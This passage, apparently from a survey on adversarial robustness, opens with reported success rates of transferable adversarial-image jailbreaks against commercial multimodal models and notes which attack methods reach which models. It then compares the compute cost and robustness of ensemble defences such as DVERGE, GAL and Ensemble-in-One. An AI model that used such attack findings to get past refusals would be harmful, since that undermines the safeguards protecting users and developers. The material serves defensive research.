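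Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't claiming that transferable attacks don't exist, and newer work has found some. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) computed pictures on one open model, Qwen-VL, and sent them to three commercial systems from 2024. On average, they succeeded 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, against 5.9% to 11.6% for an earlier attack. On Gemini, the rate ranged from 11.4% to 58.7% across sets of requests. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, and the success rates include any harmful requests that a system would have answered without the altered picture. Most attempts still failed, but these rates are well above the near-zero transfer of 2024.

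Attacks that only change how a model interprets a picture succeed much more often. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack tries to make a model mistake one picture for another chosen in advance. It beat the best earlier attack by 29 to 31 percentage points on the GPT-5.6 models, but by only 7 on Claude and 10 on Gemini.

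These results don't directly contradict the failures of 2024, because here the attacker doesn't have to overcome a refusal. Vision networks trained on similar captioned images may well agree on what an image shows, while each developer trains refusals in its own way. If so, systems from different companies could share mistakes about images much more than they share jailbreaks. But the attack methods also differ, and no experiment has compared the two goals while holding everything else fixed.

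Some models resist the most widely effective attacks but are vulnerable to others that work on fewer models. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested one fixed set of attacked inputs on nine open models and six commercial ones. The method that worked on the most models did badly against Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were particularly vulnerable to a different method that was less effective against the open models. Testing only the first method would have made the two Claude models look safe, but an attacker with both methods can reach nearly the whole pool.

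## Computing cost and comparison with a single larger network

Each company in a model pool pays for its own model, but a developer who defends one service with several networks pays for all of them. The developer could instead use the same computation to train a single larger network adversarially. A diverse system is worth building only if it outperforms that larger network, and few researchers have made this comparison.

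### Where the costs arise

An ensemble of N networks needs N times as much computation per input as one member. A branched network needs less, because its shared layers run only once. If those layers account for a fraction s of one network's computation, the cost relative to one network is

s + N(1 − s)

With s = 0.5 and four branches, the computation is 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times that of a single network. Sharing layers saves less storage than computation, because the early layers of a convolutional network apply a few small filters across the whole image and so do a lot of computation with few weights. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first half of the computation uses only about 6% of the weights, so four branches that split at that point need about 3.8 times the storage of a single network.

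Sharing fewer layers takes more computation but may also protect better. If every layer takes the same amount of computation, Wiedeman and Wang's two-path autoencoder needs 1.33 times as much as a single path in its basic version, and 1.67 and 2 times as much in the versions that share fewer layers. With each reduction in sharing, at least one path was more likely to withstand an attack.

A system that sends each input to one randomly chosen network runs only that network, so it needs extra resources only for training and storage. DivNet avoids the extra training because it derives its variants from an already trained network.

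Adversarial training is slow because each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. With k steps, a batch takes about k + 1 pairs of passes instead of one. Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks on one graphics card, which took 1.0 hour with ordinary training and 11.5 hours with adversarial training using a ten-step attack, close to the predicted factor of 11.

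Penalties for similarity add computation that depends on the number of pairs of members, N(N − 1)/2, which is 3 for three members and 28 for eight. Comparing pairs takes little computation in GAL, which computes each member's gradient only once. The heavier computation comes from the second derivatives that training needs to work out how each weight affects those gradients. GAL took 7.5 hours in the same test, although it uses no attack steps.

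DVERGE takes ten steps to compute each member's misleading images, then trains every member on the images from each of the others in separate passes. This requires 10N + N(N − 1) pairs of passes per batch, or 36 for three members and 136 for eight. The actual amount of computation is a little lower, because the ten steps run only as far as the chosen layer. Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-in-One*, describe the training computation as growing with N², but by this count the N(N − 1) term exceeds the 10N term only when there are more than 11 members.

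### What researchers have reported

Cai and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a large ensemble while running one network. They duplicated each of the 21 convolutional layers in a ResNet-20 and used a random switch to select one copy of each layer, which gives 2²¹, or about two million, possible paths. At each training step they sampled three paths and trained them with DVERGE's method. They then kept only one path and fine-tuned it.

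Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, propose iGAT, which improves an existing ensemble by training it on attacks against the ensemble as a whole. Each attacked image goes to one member, chosen at random but with a strong preference for members that already classify it relatively well. Giving each of eight members an eighth of these images reduced the time for 1,000 images only from 5.63 to 5.42 seconds, probably because computing the attacks on all eight members takes most of the time.

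The table gives the published costs on CIFAR-10:

| System | Training | Networks run per input | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-20, ordinary training | 1.0 hour | 3 | One TITAN Xp |
| The same with ADP | 2.0 hours | 3 | One TITAN Xp |
| The same with GAL | 7.5 hours | 3 | One TITAN Xp |
| The same with DVERGE | 10.5 hours | 3 | One TITAN Xp |
| The same with adversarial training | 11.5 hours | 3 | One TITAN Xp |
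| Ensemble-in-One | 200 epochs, then 40 of fine-tuning | 1 | Not stated |
| iGAT applied to ADP, eight ResNet-20 | 163 epochs (691 for ADP alone) | 8 | One V100 |
| BORT, four wide residual branches | 50 epochs per branch | 1, with 4 stored | Not stated |
| CEAR, five ResNet-110 | Not stated | 5 (162 to 171 seconds for 10,000 images; 33 for one network) | One Tesla T4 |

Epochs are a poor measure of computation because they can involve very different amounts of work. BORT's 50 epochs per branch include a ten-step attack on every batch, so its four branches need about as much computation as 2,200 ordinary epochs. iGAT's 163 epochs may be in addition to the training that produced the original ensemble. The running times that Sadig and colleagues measured for CEAR are easier to interpret, since five times 33 seconds is 165 seconds.

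### Two networks against one wider network

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared two ways of roughly doubling the size of a wide residual network of width 10, either adding a second network of the same size or using a single network of width 15. Weights and computation both grow roughly with the square of the width, so the wider network needs about 2.25 times as much of each as the original, compared with twice as much for the pair.

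They adversarially trained every system on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with 500 steps of PGD:

| System | Approximate cost | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, width 10 | 1 | 84% | 44% |
| One network, width 15 | 2.25 | 85% | 47% |
| Two of width 10, trained separately | 2 | – | 47% |
| Two of width 10, trained as one model | 2 | 87% | 52% |

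Two networks trained as one model beat the single wider network by five points under attack and two points on clean images. Each training attack targeted the average of the two networks, and the weight updates improved that average. Training used no diversity penalty, and the two networks differed only in their random starting weights. Two networks trained separately and then averaged had no advantage over the wider network.

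The gap may be smaller than five points. Averaging probabilities can weaken the gradients that an attacker follows, so Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked a four-member version through the scores that come before the probabilities. Its accuracy was 49.7% under this attack, compared with 52% under 20-step PGD. They did not report this test for the wider network.

Going from two members to four also added little accuracy, with no gain under 20-step PGD and one point on clean images. The four members were poor classifiers individually, with accuracies of 49% to 79% on clean images and 24% to 44% under attack. Training them as one model had produced something closer to a single network with four branches and no shared layers than to four networks that could each classify well alone.

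This kind of matched test is rare. None of the papers that introduced DVERGE, Ensemble-in-One, iGAT, BORT and CEAR includes a single network that matches the whole system in size or computation.

Deng and Mu's ensemble outperformed a larger single network, but that network's accuracy under attack was low for its architecture. Eight ResNet-20 networks trained with iGAT had 84.95% clean accuracy and 46.25% under PGD at 8/255, against 81.23% and 38.33% for one adversarially trained ResNet-18. The ensemble has about a fifth as many weights and needs about 60% as much computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag's adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks kept about 49% to 52% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, and even their single ResNet-20 networks kept 42% to 46%. The training and attacks differed, but a better-trained baseline could well remove the ensemble's lead.

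They also prove a theorem that favours ensembles, for simple fully connected networks and pairs of similar images from different classes. Let p be the chance that a network confidently classifies a given image of the pair correctly but gives the other image the same label. A single network's expected error on the pair is then 1 − p + p²/2, and the error of two averaged networks is at most

1 − 3p² + 3p³ − ¾p⁴

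At p = 0.5 these are 62.5% and 57.8%, and the pair of networks has the lower error whenever p is above about 0.425. The gain comes from cases in which each network is right about a different image. Each is more confident about the image it gets right, so the average gets both right. But the proof assumes that the two networks' successes are independent, and it compares the pair with a single network of the same kind, which needs only half the computation.

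Huang and colleagues' published results allow a rough comparison for BORT. Four branches of their smaller design hold about 146 million weights, and one branch of their largest design holds about 267 million. The larger branch alone kept 54.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The four smaller ones probably keep between 51% and 57%, after allowing for the weakness of the original attacks. The four-branch system therefore has no clear advantage for a developer who is short of storage. It needs only about a seventh of the larger network's computation per input, but so does a single small branch, which kept 51.5%.

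### Running one member instead of all

A single network from an ensemble can keep much of the benefit of diversity training. Cai and colleagues took one network from each of the DVERGE ensembles released by Yang and colleagues and attacked it using surrogate models from outside the ensemble, with a perturbation budget of 0.03. The network from the three-member ensemble kept 49.6% accuracy, while Yang and colleagues had measured 51.0% for all three together. Tripling the computation added 1.4 points under attack and 1.8 on clean images. For the eight-member ensemble, accuracy under attack was 57.4% with one network and 65.0% with all eight.

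The single path from Ensemble-in-One did better than either individual network. It kept 64.1% accuracy under the same outside attack and 51.9% under a white-box attack at 0.01, with 88.5% clean accuracy. Cai and colleagues conclude that it outperforms whole ensembles. Yang and colleagues published slightly higher averages for eight members (65.0%, 56.5% and 91.1%), but the single path needs an eighth of the computation.

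Combining three paths added only 1.8 points under outside attack, though it added 9.6 under white-box attack. The paths share many of their weights, and attacks transferred between them much more often than between DVERGE's separate networks. Adding a third copy of each layer made the results worse, probably because each path was trained less often.

### What diversity costs in clean accuracy

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of DVERGE's training by changing the perturbation budget of the misleading images. A larger budget lets those images imitate another class more closely, so the ensemble's members have to differ more.

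| Members | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Outside attack, 0.03 | White-box attack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 92.9% | 4.2% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 92.7% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 91.4% | 53.2% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 91.3% | 42.8% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 91.1% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 89.2% | 71.3% | 52.4% |

With three members, accuracy against outside attackers rises by 49 points while clean accuracy falls by 1.5. With eight, the first increase in strength causes almost no loss of accuracy. The second raises accuracy against outside attackers by 7.7 points, but lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy against a white-box attacker by 5.5.

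Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised this budget in their own method, and the gains in robustness eventually stopped. Sampling more paths per training step also made the final network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images.

Most of the loss in clean accuracy probably occurs because each member has to avoid non-robust features that the others use. One member of the eight-member DVERGE ensemble was 86.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.9% for one member of an ordinary ensemble. Averaging all eight members narrows this gap, raising accuracy to 91.1% for DVERGE and 94.4% for the ordinary ensemble. An ensemble trained for diversity therefore loses more accuracy when only one member is run, which limits how much computation can be saved that way.

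DVERGE's training images are another likely source of the loss. After initial training on ordinary images, the members train only on the misleading versions, and a larger budget moves these further from the images the ensemble must classify.

DVERGE raised clean accuracy in adversarially trained ensembles but somewhat reduced their white-box robustness. Extra computation can also recover clean accuracy without a diversity penalty. *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020) describes an ensemble of eight networks, each trained against a smaller perturbation than the ensemble must withstand. Its clean accuracy was 6.4% higher than that of one network trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the two were about equally robust at that budget. The ensemble used eight times the computation, so a larger single network might have closed part of the gap.

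Adding members to an ensemble can by itself shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. When Yang and colleagues combined DVERGE with adversarial training, each member's loss had one adversarial term and one diversity term for every other member, so an increase from three members to eight raised the number of diversity terms from two to seven. Clean accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.0%, but white-box accuracy at 0.03 fell from 44.1% to 40.8%, even though the larger ensemble needs 2.7 times the computation. Halving the weight of the diversity terms moved the eight-member ensemble back towards robustness. *TRS* averages its penalty over all pairs, which keeps the total weight steady as members are added. With adversarial training alone, the same increase in members raised white-box accuracy by only 0.7 points.
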